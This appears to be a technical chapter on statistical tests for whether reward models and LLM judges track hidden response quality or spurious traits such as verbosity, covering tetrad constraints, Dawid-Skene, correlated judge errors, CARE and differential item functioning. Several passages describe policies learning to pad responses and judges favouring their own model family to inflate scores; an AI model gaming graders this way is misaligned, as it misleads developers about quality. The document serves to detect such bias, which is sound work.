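A tied pair shows only that the reward model ignores length when both answers are off topic. The model could still reward length when the answers are relevant, because a neural network can learn to treat the two cases differently. The test with short correct answers is evidence against this.

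The pairs that differ in quality have the same weakness as other rewrites, in that spurious attributes may change along with the target, as the paper acknowledges. In one of its examples, the version with improved accuracy is also longer. If most improvements add words, these pairs train the reward model to prefer longer responses, and the tied pairs have to counteract that. A developer could check for this by comparing the lengths of the improved and original versions, and could balance them before training.

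Crome also depends on a language model's criteria for a good answer. When a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash in writing the criteria and rewrites, the RewardBench average fell from 87.8% to 85.2%, and average accuracy on the meaning-preserving changes fell from 73.1% to 67.9%. Both lower scores still beat Liu and colleagues' method. But if the criteria treat confident detail as accuracy, Crome will train the reward model to do the same, and checking the rewrites with the model that wrote the criteria wouldn't reveal the mistake.

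## Inferring hidden quality from several graders

A developer with several graders can learn something about quality without observing it or rewriting any response. If the graders have nothing in common except that they all respond to quality, the correlations between their scores must follow a pattern, which the developer can test against data.

### One factor behind every score

The *one-factor model* treats each grader's score as a multiple of hidden quality plus an error of its own:

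$$S_j = \lambda_j Q + e_j.$$

The number $\lambda_j$ is the grader's *loading*. If we measure quality and every score in standard deviations from their averages, the loading is the correlation between quality and that grader's score. The errors are unrelated to quality and to each other. The model's causal graph has an arrow from Q to every score, and the scores have no other common cause.

Two graders' scores are then correlated only through quality, and the correlation is the product of their loadings, $r_{ij} = \lambda_i\lambda_j$. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, give a correlation of 0.72. A developer who observes only this correlation cannot recover the two loadings, because loadings of 1 and 0.72 would produce the same value.

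A third grader makes this possible. With three correlations we can solve for each loading:

$$\lambda_1^2 = \frac{r_{12}\,r_{13}}{r_{23}}.$$

If the third grader has a loading of 0.7, the first grader's squared loading is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so its loading is 0.9. If the model is right, three graders are enough to work out how well each one tracks quality, without human labels. But almost any three correlations can be matched by some set of three loadings, so they provide little test of the model. The model fails only if the loadings it implies are impossible. For example, correlations of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5 would require a squared loading of 1.28, and no loading can exceed 1.

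Four graders have six correlations and still only four loadings. Split the four into two pairs and multiply the two correlations. The result is $\lambda_1\lambda_2\lambda_3\lambda_4$ however we pair them, so

$$r_{12}\,r_{34} = r_{13}\,r_{24} = r_{14}\,r_{23}.$$

These equalities are the *tetrad constraints*. The idea goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman. In 1904 he argued that one general ability lay behind pupils' marks in classics, French, English and mathematics, as Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recount in *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable*.

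### A shared taste that the test detects

Suppose four graders have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on quality. Graders 1 and 2 also reward verbosity, each with a loading of 0.4 on it, and verbosity is unrelated to quality. This adds 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 to the correlation between graders 1 and 2 and leaves the other correlations unchanged.

| Product | Quality only | Graders 1 and 2 also like verbosity |
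|---|---|---|
| $r_{12}\,r_{34}$ | 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024 | 0.88 × 0.42 = 0.3696 |
| $r_{13}\,r_{24}$ | 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.3024 | 0.3024 |
| $r_{14}\,r_{23}$ | 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024 | 0.3024 |

The first product no longer matches the others, which suggests a problem with graders 1 and 2, or possibly with graders 3 and 4. The six correlations can't rule out the second pair, because loadings of about 0.99, 0.88, 0.63 and 0.54, with a small taste shared by graders 3 and 4, would produce exactly the same correlations. Adding a fifth grader could identify the pair responsible. If the mismatch remains when grader 5 replaces grader 4, it comes from graders 1 and 2.

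Someone with only the first three graders would get no warning. The three-grader formula would give grader 1 a loading of 0.99 instead of 0.9, because it treats the shared preference for verbosity as evidence of accuracy.

The three products never match exactly in real data, so a test has to allow for random variation. If scores are normally distributed, a few hundred independent responses would give roughly an even chance of detecting the mismatch in the table at the 5% level. Subtracting each grader's average score for the prompt keeps the prompt from acting as another shared cause.

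### A shared taste that the test misses

Suppose instead that the quality loadings are 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and that each grader's loading on verbosity is the same as its loading on quality. The correlation between graders 1 and 2 is 0.6 × 0.5 for quality plus 0.6 × 0.5 for verbosity, or 0.6. Every other correlation doubles in the same way, and the three products are

$$0.60 \times 0.24 = 0.48 \times 0.30 = 0.36 \times 0.40 = 0.144.$$

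The test passes, but the factor behind the scores is now an equal mixture of quality and verbosity, $F = (Q+V)/\sqrt{2}$, and its correlation with quality is only $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71.

More data would not help, because the correlations fit the one-factor model perfectly. Reweighting the graders would not help either, because each score is a multiple of $Q + V$ plus error, so any weighted average of the scores weights verbosity and quality equally. A policy trained on that average would get as much reward from one standard deviation of extra verbosity as from one of extra quality.

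The tetrad constraints test whether the scores have a single common source, but that source need not be quality. Four graders that responded only to length would also pass.

The test can pass even when the graders measure different things. According to *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012), all three products match if three variables share one hidden cause and the fourth has another, however the two causes are related. So a developer could combine three graders of accuracy with one grader of friendliness and see no mismatch. With two graders of each kind, only one of the three equalities has to hold, so the test might detect the problem.

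### When scores aren't proportional to quality

The tetrad constraints also assume that scores rise linearly with quality. Many graders violate this assumption, for example by giving 9 or 10 to everything decent, so their scores flatten near the top of the scale.

Suppose quality has a standard normal distribution, two graders' scores follow $Q - 0.2Q^2$ plus error, and the other two follow $Q$ plus error. The squared terms add 0.08 to the covariance between the first two graders, so one product of covariances is 1.08 and the others are 1. With enough data the test will reject, as it would if the first two graders shared a taste, even though all four respond only to quality. Ying and colleagues give a general version of this example.

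*Causal Clustering for 1-Factor Measurement Models on Data with Various Types* (2020) shows that the constraints still hold when one of four graders is nonlinear, provided the other three are linear and all hidden variables are normally distributed. This is true even if the nonlinear grader gives only yes-or-no answers. The constraints can fail if a second grader is also nonlinear.

Ying and colleagues propose a test that allows for curved relationships between quality and scores. It transforms two graders' scores separately so that each set responds to quality, on average, in the same way as a third grader's scores. If quality is the only common cause, all three sets of scores should have the same average at every value of a fourth grader's score. When the transformations are straight lines, this reduces to the ordinary tetrad constraints. The researchers applied the test to mental ability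 scores and to survey answers about dishonesty, and a single common factor was consistent with both. The test requires that suitable transformations exist and that the data determine them uniquely, so for ratings in categories the two transformed graders must use the same number of categories. The test doesn't help when graders respond to a shared taste in proportion to their response to quality, since their scores then fit the one-factor model exactly.

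### Yes-or-no grades

For graders that only approve or reject, the standard counterpart is a model that Dawid and Skene proposed in 1979. Each response is truly good or bad, and each grader has two accuracy rates, which *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) writes as

$$\alpha_j = P(\text{approves} \mid \text{good}), \qquad \beta_j = P(\text{rejects} \mid \text{bad}).$$

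The crucial assumption is that graders' errors are independent once we know whether a response is good. An algorithm uses the votes to estimate which responses are good, giving more weight to graders that seem accurate. It then uses those estimates to update each grader's accuracy, and repeats both steps.

As with numerical scores, three graders are enough to estimate the model and four are needed to test it properly. Three yes-or-no graders can vote in eight patterns, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns, namely two rates per grader and the share of good responses. With four graders there are fifteen numbers and nine unknowns. The tetrad constraints carry over as well. If a share $\pi$ of responses is good, the covariance between two graders' votes is

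$$\pi(1-\pi)(\alpha_i+\beta_i-1)(\alpha_j+\beta_j-1),$$

which is again a product of one term per grader and a constant. (The data alone can't say which group of responses is the good one, so we also have to assume that most graders do better than chance.)

The inferred probability that a response is good depends heavily on whether the graders' errors are independent. Suppose half of all responses are good and three graders are each right 80% of the time. One approval multiplies the odds that a response is good by 0.8/0.2 = 4. If errors are independent, three approvals give odds of 64 to 1, or a probability of 98.5%. If the graders always make the same mistakes, the second and third approvals add no information, and the probability is 80%.

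### How often language models err together

Language models make the same mistakes far more often than independent graders would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. On a test of Colombian law, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, fewer than the best single model (90.5%).

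Models show the same tendency when they judge as when they answer questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli then compared their decisions with the majority view of 100 people. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied judges that choose the better of two responses. Both papers apply the design-effect formula to judges instead of responses to calculate how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to.

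| Judges | Task | Average error correlation | Worth this many independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| nine models (Kohli) | sentence pairs (MNLI) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| the same nine | preferences (RewardBench) | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| five open-weight models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | RewardBench | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | RewardBench | 0.56 | 1.4 |

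The last column measures how precisely the judges' votes estimate an average, and doesn't directly predict how often a majority vote is right. Kohli found that the majority vote was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 pairs and wrong on about 9% of those. Using only one model per family didn't help, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

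Some items are harder than others, which would lead judges to make errors on the same items even without shared tastes. Kohli controlled for difficulty by grouping items by how much people disagreed about them, but this explained only 7% of the shortfall in accuracy (13.5% with finer groups). The judges' errors also remained correlated among items with the same correct answer, which contradicts the Dawid-Skene assumption.

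The figure of 0.56 for the three strongest judges deserves more caution. These judges were right on about 92% of 400 pairs, so each made only about 32 errors, and some of those may be due to wrong labels in the benchmark. If 3% of labels were wrong, and the three judges otherwise made independent mistakes 5% of the time, their measured errors would correlate at about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing labels barely changed the figure for the ten open-weight judges, but those judges are wrong more than a third of the time, so a few wrong labels affect their figure much less.

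Correlated errors can make the Dawid-Skene model less accurate than majority voting. The model treats graders that agree as accurate, so it gives the most weight to graders that share mistakes. On Kohli's sentence pairs it scored 70.7%, slightly below majority voting, though it scored slightly higher than majority voting on another dataset. Zhao and colleagues found a much larger gap on one dataset, where the model was right on 55.1% of preferences and majority voting was right on 70.1%.

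Dependence between judges also makes estimates of the share of good responses less accurate. In simulations in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), the error of an estimate from three judges without labels rose from 0.0085 to 0.0343 as the judges became more dependent. The error stayed below 0.01 when the estimate also used human checks on a random 10% of cases. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) points out that without the independence assumption, the votes determine only a range for the true share. For example, if a judge approves 70% of responses and we know only that it is wrong on at most 20% of them all, the true share of good responses could be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

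### CARE: modelling the shared errors

CARE (Zhao et al., ICML 2026) explicitly models the tastes that judges share. In its model, scores depend on hidden quality and on one or more hidden confounders, such as verbosity, and pairs of judges may also have direct links. CARE-SVD, the version for numerical scores, assumes that all variables are normally distributed.

CARE-SVD starts from the inverse of the table of covariances between judges. In this inverse table, a zero means that two judges' scores are unrelated once the scores of all the others are held fixed. If there were no hidden variables, most entries would be zero, because only directly linked judges would have a non-zero entry. Each hidden factor fills in the table, but in a regular way, since its contribution to an entry is a product of one number per judge. The inverse table $\Theta$ is therefore the difference between two simpler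 ones:

$$\Theta = D - F,$$

where $D$ is *sparse* (mostly zeros) and holds the direct links, and $F$ is *low-rank* (built from a few factors) and holds the effects of the hidden variables. CARE finds them by minimizing

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\hat\Theta - (D - F)\|_F^2 + \gamma\big(\|D\|_1 + \tau\|F\|_*\big).$$

The first term measures how badly $D - F$ fits the observed table $\hat\Theta$. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in $D$, which favours zeros, and the third adds up the strengths of the factors in $F$, which favours having few of them. The constants $\gamma$ and $\tau$ weight these two penalties. CARE then splits $F$ into separate factors, selects one as the quality factor, and weights the judges by their connection to it.

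### What lets CARE separate quality from verbosity

Splitting $F$ into factors is the hard part. If judges have loadings $\lambda_j$ on quality and $\nu_j$ on verbosity, the correlation between two of them is $\lambda_i\lambda_j + \nu_i\nu_j$. The factors "quality plus verbosity" and "quality minus verbosity", with loadings $(\lambda_j+\nu_j)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(\lambda_j-\nu_j)/\sqrt{2}$, give exactly the same correlations, so we can't tell from the correlations which pair of factors is right.

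Zhao and colleagues prove that CARE-SVD recovers the right factors under further conditions. The factors must differ in strength and be unrelated once the judges' scores are held fixed. The judges' connections to different factors must also be *orthogonal*, which means that multiplying each judge's connection to quality by its connection to verbosity and adding up the products gives zero.

This requirement is demanding because, if no judge penalizes quality or verbosity, the total can be zero only if no judge responds to both. A judge that rewards both, which is the case developers worry about most, breaks the condition. Its score is then a collider between quality and verbosity, so holding the score fixed makes them related and breaks the other condition too. The proof tolerates small violations of orthogonality, with an error that grows with the violation and shrinks as the gap between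 the factors' strengths widens. For larger violations, the researchers suggest subtracting the weights of the other factors from those for quality. In a simulation, this improved results when the factors overlapped and made them slightly worse when they didn't.

Leaving the confounders out has a cost that the paper also quantifies. Suppose we fit a single factor when there are really several. Provided that the confounders together are at most half as strong as quality, the distance between the fitted weights and the right ones (both scaled to length 1) is at most

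$$2 \times \frac{\text{strength of the confounders}}{\text{strength of quality}}.$$

If the confounders are a quarter as strong, the distance is at most 0.5, or an angle of about 29 degrees. The actual error may be much smaller.

The second version, CARE-Tensor, avoids the ambiguity by using more than correlations. It treats quality and the confounder as yes-or-no variables, which gives four possible states, such as "good and verbose". It uses the estimated direct links to divide the judges into three groups, with no links between groups, and averages the products of three scores, one from each group. If the groups are independent given the state, these averages are a sum of four parts, one per state, and under fairly general conditions only one set of parts fits. This extends the reasoning by which three yes-or-no graders identify the Dawid-Skene model, but here the errors need to be independent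 only given both quality and the confounder.

In a simulation with 12 judges, choosing the groups at random instead of from the estimated links made the error more than ten times larger.

### How well CARE works

Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 public benchmarks, using small language models (at most 14 billion parameters) as judges. On the six benchmarks with numerical ratings, CARE-SVD had a lower average error than every other method. The headline result is a 26.8% reduction in error relative to majority voting on UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated assistant replies. Majority voting is a poor way to combine ratings on a ten-point scale, and the reduction is about 9% relative to a plain average. The reductions range from about 3% to 25% relative to the best existing method on each dataset.

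The other six benchmarks involve preferences or yes-or-no labels. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Best existing method | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7 | 55.1 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 69.1 | 73.9 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| PKU, better response | 70.1 | 73.4 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| PKU, safer response | 69.8 | 73.5 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
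| SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) | 62.6 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Summarize from Feedback | 60.0 | 71.8 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

CARE-Tensor beats the best existing method on five of the six datasets, which is impressive because the best existing method differs from dataset to dataset. CARE-SVD does so on only two and is little better than chance on SHP, so the tensor version is the better choice for a developer with preference data.

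The paper describes CARE as working without ground-truth labels, but the experiments used some to tune it. The researchers set aside 15% of each dataset and chose the penalty strengths that performed best on that portion. Majority voting and averaging have no settings to tune, so they don't need labels for this. For a dataset of 5,000 responses, 15% is 750 labelled examples, enough that someone could also use them to check the judges directly.

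CARE also reduced the effect of superficial changes. Adding emojis or decorative formatting to answers moved CARE's combined score by 0.375 points on average, compared with 0.506 for the plain average. Adding fake citations moved them by 0.233 and 0.325. In an earlier account, *Quantifying and Exploiting Latent Structure in Machine Learning*, Zhao (2025) reports that CARE was less effective against gender bias and logical fallacies, and suggests that these may change an answer's real quality.

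### Is the strongest shared factor quality?

CARE-SVD usually treats the strongest factor the judges share as quality. The researchers checked this rule by treating each recovered factor in turn as quality and comparing the results with human ratings. The strongest factor gave the lowest error on all six rating datasets. But CARE found only one sizable factor on two of them, so there was a choice between factors on only the other four.

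They also built a case where the rule fails. Most of the simulated scores depended only on the confounder, and as its influence grew, CARE-SVD's accuracy fell towards chance. CARE-Tensor stayed accurate, but the researchers gave it the correct grouping of judges and used a small labelled sample to identify the good states.

How plausible the rule is depends on the responses as well as the judges, because a factor's strength reflects how much it varies in the data. In a mixed collection of good and terrible answers, quality probably dominates. Late in training, a policy's responses may all be about equally good but differ widely in length. Length could then easily explain more of the same judges' shared variation than quality does.

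In another experiment, the researchers combined ten language models with two human raters and two simple programs that responded to length or particular words. CARE separated them fairly well. On the quality factor, the best models had weights of 0.7 to 0.8, the humans about 0.34 and the programs below 0.1. The length program dominated the second factor, with a weight of 0.74, and one small model, Gemma-3-1B, had 0.60. This case is easier than the worked example because few judges favored length. The humans' weight on the factor called quality is less than half that of the best models, which is a little worrying. The humans may just be noisier raters, or the factor may partly represent what language models have in common.

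A small set of human-rated responses, which Zhao and colleagues call anchors, can replace the rule. The developer picks the factor that agrees best with the human ratings. This takes few ratings when some factors agree with them much better than others. For example, with 50 rated responses, a factor that correlates at 0.7 with the ratings will nearly always beat one that correlates at 0.2. But if the raters reward length, the developer may pick the wrong factor.

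A developer can use anchors to choose between factors, but not to separate quality from whatever else is mixed into a single factor. In the example where all the products were 0.144, there is only one factor. Accurate human ratings would show that it correlates at only 0.71 with quality, but reweighting the four graders would not improve that correlation. The developer would need a grader with different biases, or enough human labels to correct the scores.

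Hossain and colleagues use a small trusted set differently, to choose how to combine the votes. They tried rules that give less credit to agreement between judges with correlated errors, and found that the best rule depends on whether most judges share the same mistakes or only a few do. They also trained a program to choose between the rules. Given 100 human-labelled examples from each of eight factuality datasets, it chose plain majority voting every time.

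### Estimating a graph and testing one

A tetrad test checks a particular graph, in which quality is the graders' only common cause, and the data can reject it. CARE instead estimates a graph from the scores. It returns factors, links and weights for any set of scores, even those from judges that ignore quality altogether, and none of its output counts as a rejection of the graph.

A better fit is therefore weak evidence for an estimated graph. When a one-factor model fails, adding a second factor or a direct link between two graders will usually make it fit, but each addition leaves fewer constraints to test. With ten graders and no direct links, a one-factor model places 35 constraints on the correlations, a two-factor model places 26, and a six-factor model places none, so the six-factor model would fit almost any set of correlations.

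A developer can do both by splitting the responses in half, estimating the graph on one half and testing its remaining constraints on the other. In the example of four graders where the first two both favor verbose responses, the first half of the data might suggest one factor plus a link between graders 1 and 2. The link removes the constraint on $r_{12}\,r_{34}$, but the graph still implies $r_{13}\,r_{24} = r_{14}\,r_{23}$, which the developer can test on the second half. A graph with the link between graders 3 and 4 instead implies the same equation, so passing this test would not show which pair favors verbose responses.

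## Testing whether one hidden quality explains every change in scores

The tetrad constraints test whether several graders' scores vary together as they would if one factor caused them. They don't test how the scores respond when something outside the graders changes. Suppose an LLM judge gives an extra 0.35 points to everything written by models from its own family, and a developer switches to one of those models. Every response from the new policy gets the same bonus, so the bonus doesn't change the correlations among the graders' scores for those responses. A one-factor model can fit the scores for both policies perfectly, even though the switch raised the judge's scores without raising quality.

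*A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor* (VanderWeele and Vansteelandt, 2022) distinguishes basic factor models from structural ones. A *basic* model only describes how the scores relate to the factor and vary together. A *structural* model also assumes that the scores affect nothing else and that outside variables affect the scores only through the factor. Researchers often check that a basic model fits and then assume that it is structural. But the structural model makes a further prediction that data can contradict, even though the factor is hidden.

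### Scores must move in proportion to their loadings

Let $Z$ be any variable outside the factor model, such as the policy. If the model is structural, $Z$ carries no information about a score once quality is known. With $S_j = \lambda_j Q + e_j$ and errors that average zero, the average score in the group where $Z = z$ is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[S_j \mid Z=z] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[S_j \mid Q]\,\big|\, Z=z\big] = \lambda_j\,\mathbb{E}[Q \mid Z=z].$$

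Subtracting the same expression for another group, $z^*$, gives

$$\mathbb{E}[S_j \mid Z=z] - \mathbb{E}[S_j \mid Z=z^*] = \lambda_j\big(\mathbb{E}[Q \mid Z=z] - \mathbb{E}[Q \mid Z=z^*]\big).$$

The expression in brackets doesn't depend on the grader. So if we divide each grader's shift by its loading, the result must be the same for every grader, and it equals the change in average quality. This is VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's theorem.

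The proof holds whether $Z$ affects quality, results from it, or shares a common cause with it, and we don't need to adjust for that cause. Response length could therefore serve as $Z$. If better answers are longer, fair graders will all score longer answers higher, and each grader's increase will be proportional to its loading. These graders pass this test, but they would fail a test that scores are independent of length.

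The theorem is closely related to the tetrad constraints, and with two groups it amounts to a tetrad constraint in which $Z$ takes the place of a fourth grader. An outside variable therefore makes it possible to test the one-factor model with only three graders, whose scores alone provide almost no test of it.

### Testing with and without estimated loadings

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt provide two tests, $T_0$ and $T_1$. Both require $Z$ to take a limited number of values, so a developer would have to sort lengths into bins.

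$T_0$ uses estimated loadings, which the paper calls reliabilities. It has three steps:

1. Estimate the loadings from the covariances between the scores.
2. Find the average scores that best fit the data while keeping every shift proportional to its loading.
3. Measure how far the observed averages are from the fitted ones, allowing for sampling error in both the averages and the loadings.

If the structural model is right, the result follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples. For $d$ graders and $p$ groups, the distribution has $(d-1)(p-1)$ degrees of freedom, which is also its mean. $T_0$ needs at least three graders, because two don't determine the loadings. A taste that only some graders share distorts the estimated loadings, so the test may reject even when $Z$ affects the scores only through quality.

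$T_1$ avoids this problem because it doesn't estimate loadings from the covariances. It requires only that the graders' scores shift in the same proportions whichever groups we compare. For example, if moving from policy A to policy B raises two graders' scores by 0.45 and 0.40, then moving from A to C might raise them by 0.90 and 0.80, but not by 0.80 and 0.90. Two graders are enough, but $Z$ must have at least three values. The degrees of freedom are $(d-1)(p-2)$.

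However, $T_1$ tests only whether *some* set of loadings would explain the shifts. Suppose three graders have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and policy B pads its responses without improving them, which raises the scores by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. If policy C pads twice as much and raises the scores by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, its shifts are proportional to policy B's and $T_1$ passes. $T_0$ can detect the problem because the shifts aren't proportional to the graders' loadings. A developer with three graders and three policies should therefore run both tests.

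### Life satisfaction and mortality

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied the tests to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a questionnaire of five statements rated from 1 to 7. Researchers usually add up the five ratings, and earlier research had found that a single factor explained much of the variation in the answers. In an earlier analysis of 12,998 people in the Health and Retirement Study, the most satisfied third were 0.74 times as likely to die within four years as the least satisfied third, after adjusting for many other characteristics, but the results for the individual statements differed.

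| Statement, in brief | Risk ratio for death (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| my life is close to my ideal | 0.75 (0.61–0.91) |
| my conditions of life are excellent | 0.79 (0.66–0.95) |
| I am satisfied with my life | 0.72 (0.62–0.84) |
| I have got the important things I want | 0.85 (0.73–0.99) |
| I would change almost nothing | 0.98 (0.83–1.16) |

The last statement had almost no association with mortality. This alone doesn't contradict the structural model, since a statement with a low loading should have a weaker association with everything. $T_0$ accounts for the loadings. With death as $Z$ and complete records for 12,135 people, $T_0$ was 57.25, with a p-value of about $10^{-11}$. It would average 4 if the structural model were true.

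The researchers needed more than two groups for $T_1$, so they split people into four groups by whether they had died and whether they had exercised at least weekly. Among 10,362 people, the statistic was 141.73, compared with an expected 8. This is also strong evidence against the structural model, but it is weaker evidence about mortality in particular, because differences between people who exercise and people who don't may account for much of the result.

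Neither statistic measures how badly the model fails, but the risk ratios suggest that the failure is large enough to matter. Someone who used only the total score would miss that one of its five parts has little association with survival. Like the tetrad constraints, both tests also assume a linear relationship, which doesn't hold if many people give a statement the maximum rating of 7.

### A change of policy as the outside variable

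A developer can apply the theorem to graders by letting $Z$ be the policy and comparing average scores before and after it changes. No one seems to have published an application of these tests to language-model graders, so the numbers here are illustrative. Three graders have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and we measure each grader's shift in standard deviations of its scores under the old policy.

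| Grader | Loading | Shift in case A | Shift ÷ loading | Shift in case B | Shift ÷ loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 1.0 |

In case A, a rise in quality of 0.5 standard deviations explains all three shifts. In case B, the same rise explains the first two, but it should have raised grader 3's score by only 0.35. This suggests that something other than shared quality raised grader 3's score by the remaining 0.35. Grader 3 may give higher scores to its own model family, or it may reward padding, which the new policy has learned to produce.

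Detecting case B wouldn't take much data. With 100 independent responses from each policy, the gap of 0.5 between the scaled shifts of graders 1 and 3 has a standard error of about 0.16, ignoring the uncertainty in the loadings. The developer doesn't need human labels or need to know which attribute caused the gap.

But case A doesn't show that quality improved. If padding raises the three scores by 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, a policy that only pads will produce the same table. The tetrad constraints can't detect this shared taste for padding either. Graders are most likely to share a taste when they are similar models, so a developer can reduce this risk by choosing graders of different kinds.

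The loadings and the shifts must also be in the same units. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that a judge's reliability statistics partly reflect the responses it scored. The same is true of loadings. Suppose two graders' scores equal quality plus an error, and the errors have standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, the graders' loadings are 0.89 and 0.71. On a narrower set of responses, where quality has a standard deviation of 0.5, the loadings fall to 0.71 and 0.45. Combining loadings from one dataset with standardized shifts from another could therefore make fair graders fail the test.

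### Differential item functioning

Psychometricians, who study tests and questionnaires, have long faced a similar problem. If one group of students does better on an exam question than another, the question may favour that group, or the group may know more. Psychometricians call the first case *differential item functioning* (DIF), which means that people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering the question correctly. They call a real difference in ability between the groups *impact*. For graders, the response corresponds to the student, the grader to the question, and the policy to the group. DIF then means that the policy affects the score by some route other than quality.

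Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, explain why data alone can't fully separate DIF (bias in particular questions) from impact (a real difference in ability between groups). In their example, three of five questions are fair, while the fourth and fifth favour one group by 0.6 and 0.8 log odds. A researcher who wrongly assumes that the fifth question is fair will conclude that the group's ability is 0.8 higher than it is. The three fair questions will then appear biased against the group by 0.8 each, and the fourth by 0.2, and this account will fit the answers as well as the correct one.

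The same ambiguity affects case B. Perhaps quality rose by 1.0, grader 3 measured the change correctly, and the other two penalized the new policy by 0.45 and 0.40. The test shows that at least one of the three graders is wrong, but it doesn't identify which.

Psychometricians resolve this by assuming that certain questions, called *anchors*, are fair, or that most questions are. One method based on the second assumption chooses the change in ability that minimizes the total size of the remaining biases. In case B, it estimates that quality rose by 0.5 and attributes the whole discrepancy to grader 3. Assuming that most graders are fair is risky with LLM judges, because they often make the same mistakes. If two of three judges mark the new policy down for its style, the method will attribute the bias to the third. A human label could serve as the anchor instead, if the developer has good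 reason to trust it.

DIF methods can also provide more detail than a single rejection. In *uniform* DIF, one group has the same advantage at every level of ability, like the bonus for a model's own family. In *non-uniform* DIF, the advantage varies with ability. For instance, a judge might overrate a new policy's weak responses and underrate its strong ones. These errors could cancel in the average, so a comparison of average shifts would miss them. According to *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026), researchers often report the size of the DIF as well as its significance, and usually classify the size as negligible, moderate or large.

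Researchers have begun to use related methods on language models, but *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) notes that most of this work tests whether judges are reliable and agree with people. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) leaves self-preference and verbosity bias to a future analysis of differential item functioning (DIF).

In the closest existing study, *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness. They placed the models on a scale built from human ratings and tested whether each model was unusually strict or lenient on particular questions. Of the 90 combinations of model and question, 30 showed a significant difference. All nine models were more likely than expected to call a comment hate speech, but generally less likely than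 expected to say that it dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol also compared comments about 14 identity groups and found significant differences in 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group. For example, every model had a lower threshold for rating comments as hateful when they targeted Muslims.

These results depend on treating the human ratings as the standard. If people underrated the hatefulness of comments about Muslims, a model that rated them correctly would appear oversensitive. The study shows convincingly that the models' ratings differ from people's, and that the differences vary by question and by target, but it doesn't establish which ratings are correct.

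The distinction between impact and DIF also matters when a developer trains a policy on its graders' scores. Halpin and Gilbert (2024) make the corresponding point about educational and psychological treatments in *Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects are Unduly Dependent on the Specific Outcome*. If a treatment changes the thing being measured, other measures of it should also change, but they need not if the treatment affects only particular questions. Similarly, if training raises only the scores of the graders it used, a developer shouldn't expect higher scores from other graders that measure the same quality.

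### T-MEX: testing what each measurement responds to

A developer who can obtain the true values of the hidden variables for some responses can run a more direct test. Yao, Huang and colleagues propose one in *The third pillar of causal analysis?* for learned representations, which are embeddings whose numbers, or blocks of numbers, are each supposed to measure particular hidden causes and no others. Their score, T-MEX, counts how often this expectation fails.

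The T-MEX calculation starts with a table of which causes each measurement should depend on. For each pair of measurement and cause, a statistical test checks whether the two are independent when all the other causes are held fixed. The T-MEX score is the number of pairs where the test result differs from the table, so zero is best.

Yao and colleagues used simulations and ecological video, but the method could also apply to graders. Suppose one grader should measure accuracy and another clarity, and neither should respond to length. The table pairs each grader with each of these three properties, so it has six entries. We expect dependence in two of them and independence in the other four. If the accuracy grader also rewards length, and every test is correct, one entry differs from what we expected and T-MEX is 1.

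A score of 1 could also result from statistical error. With a 5% false-rejection rate and 90% power, the expected score for a pair of flawless graders is at most $4 \times 0.05 + 2 \times 0.10 = 0.4$. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one mismatch is about 34%. The total counts every mismatch equally, so a developer also needs to see which entries failed.

Holding the other causes fixed matters because a measurement can predict a variable it doesn't respond to. If length equals quality plus noise, and the noise has a quarter of the variance of quality, then a grader that measures quality perfectly will explain 80% of the variation in length. Yao and colleagues use the same reasoning to criticize common measures of representation quality that rely on prediction or correlation.

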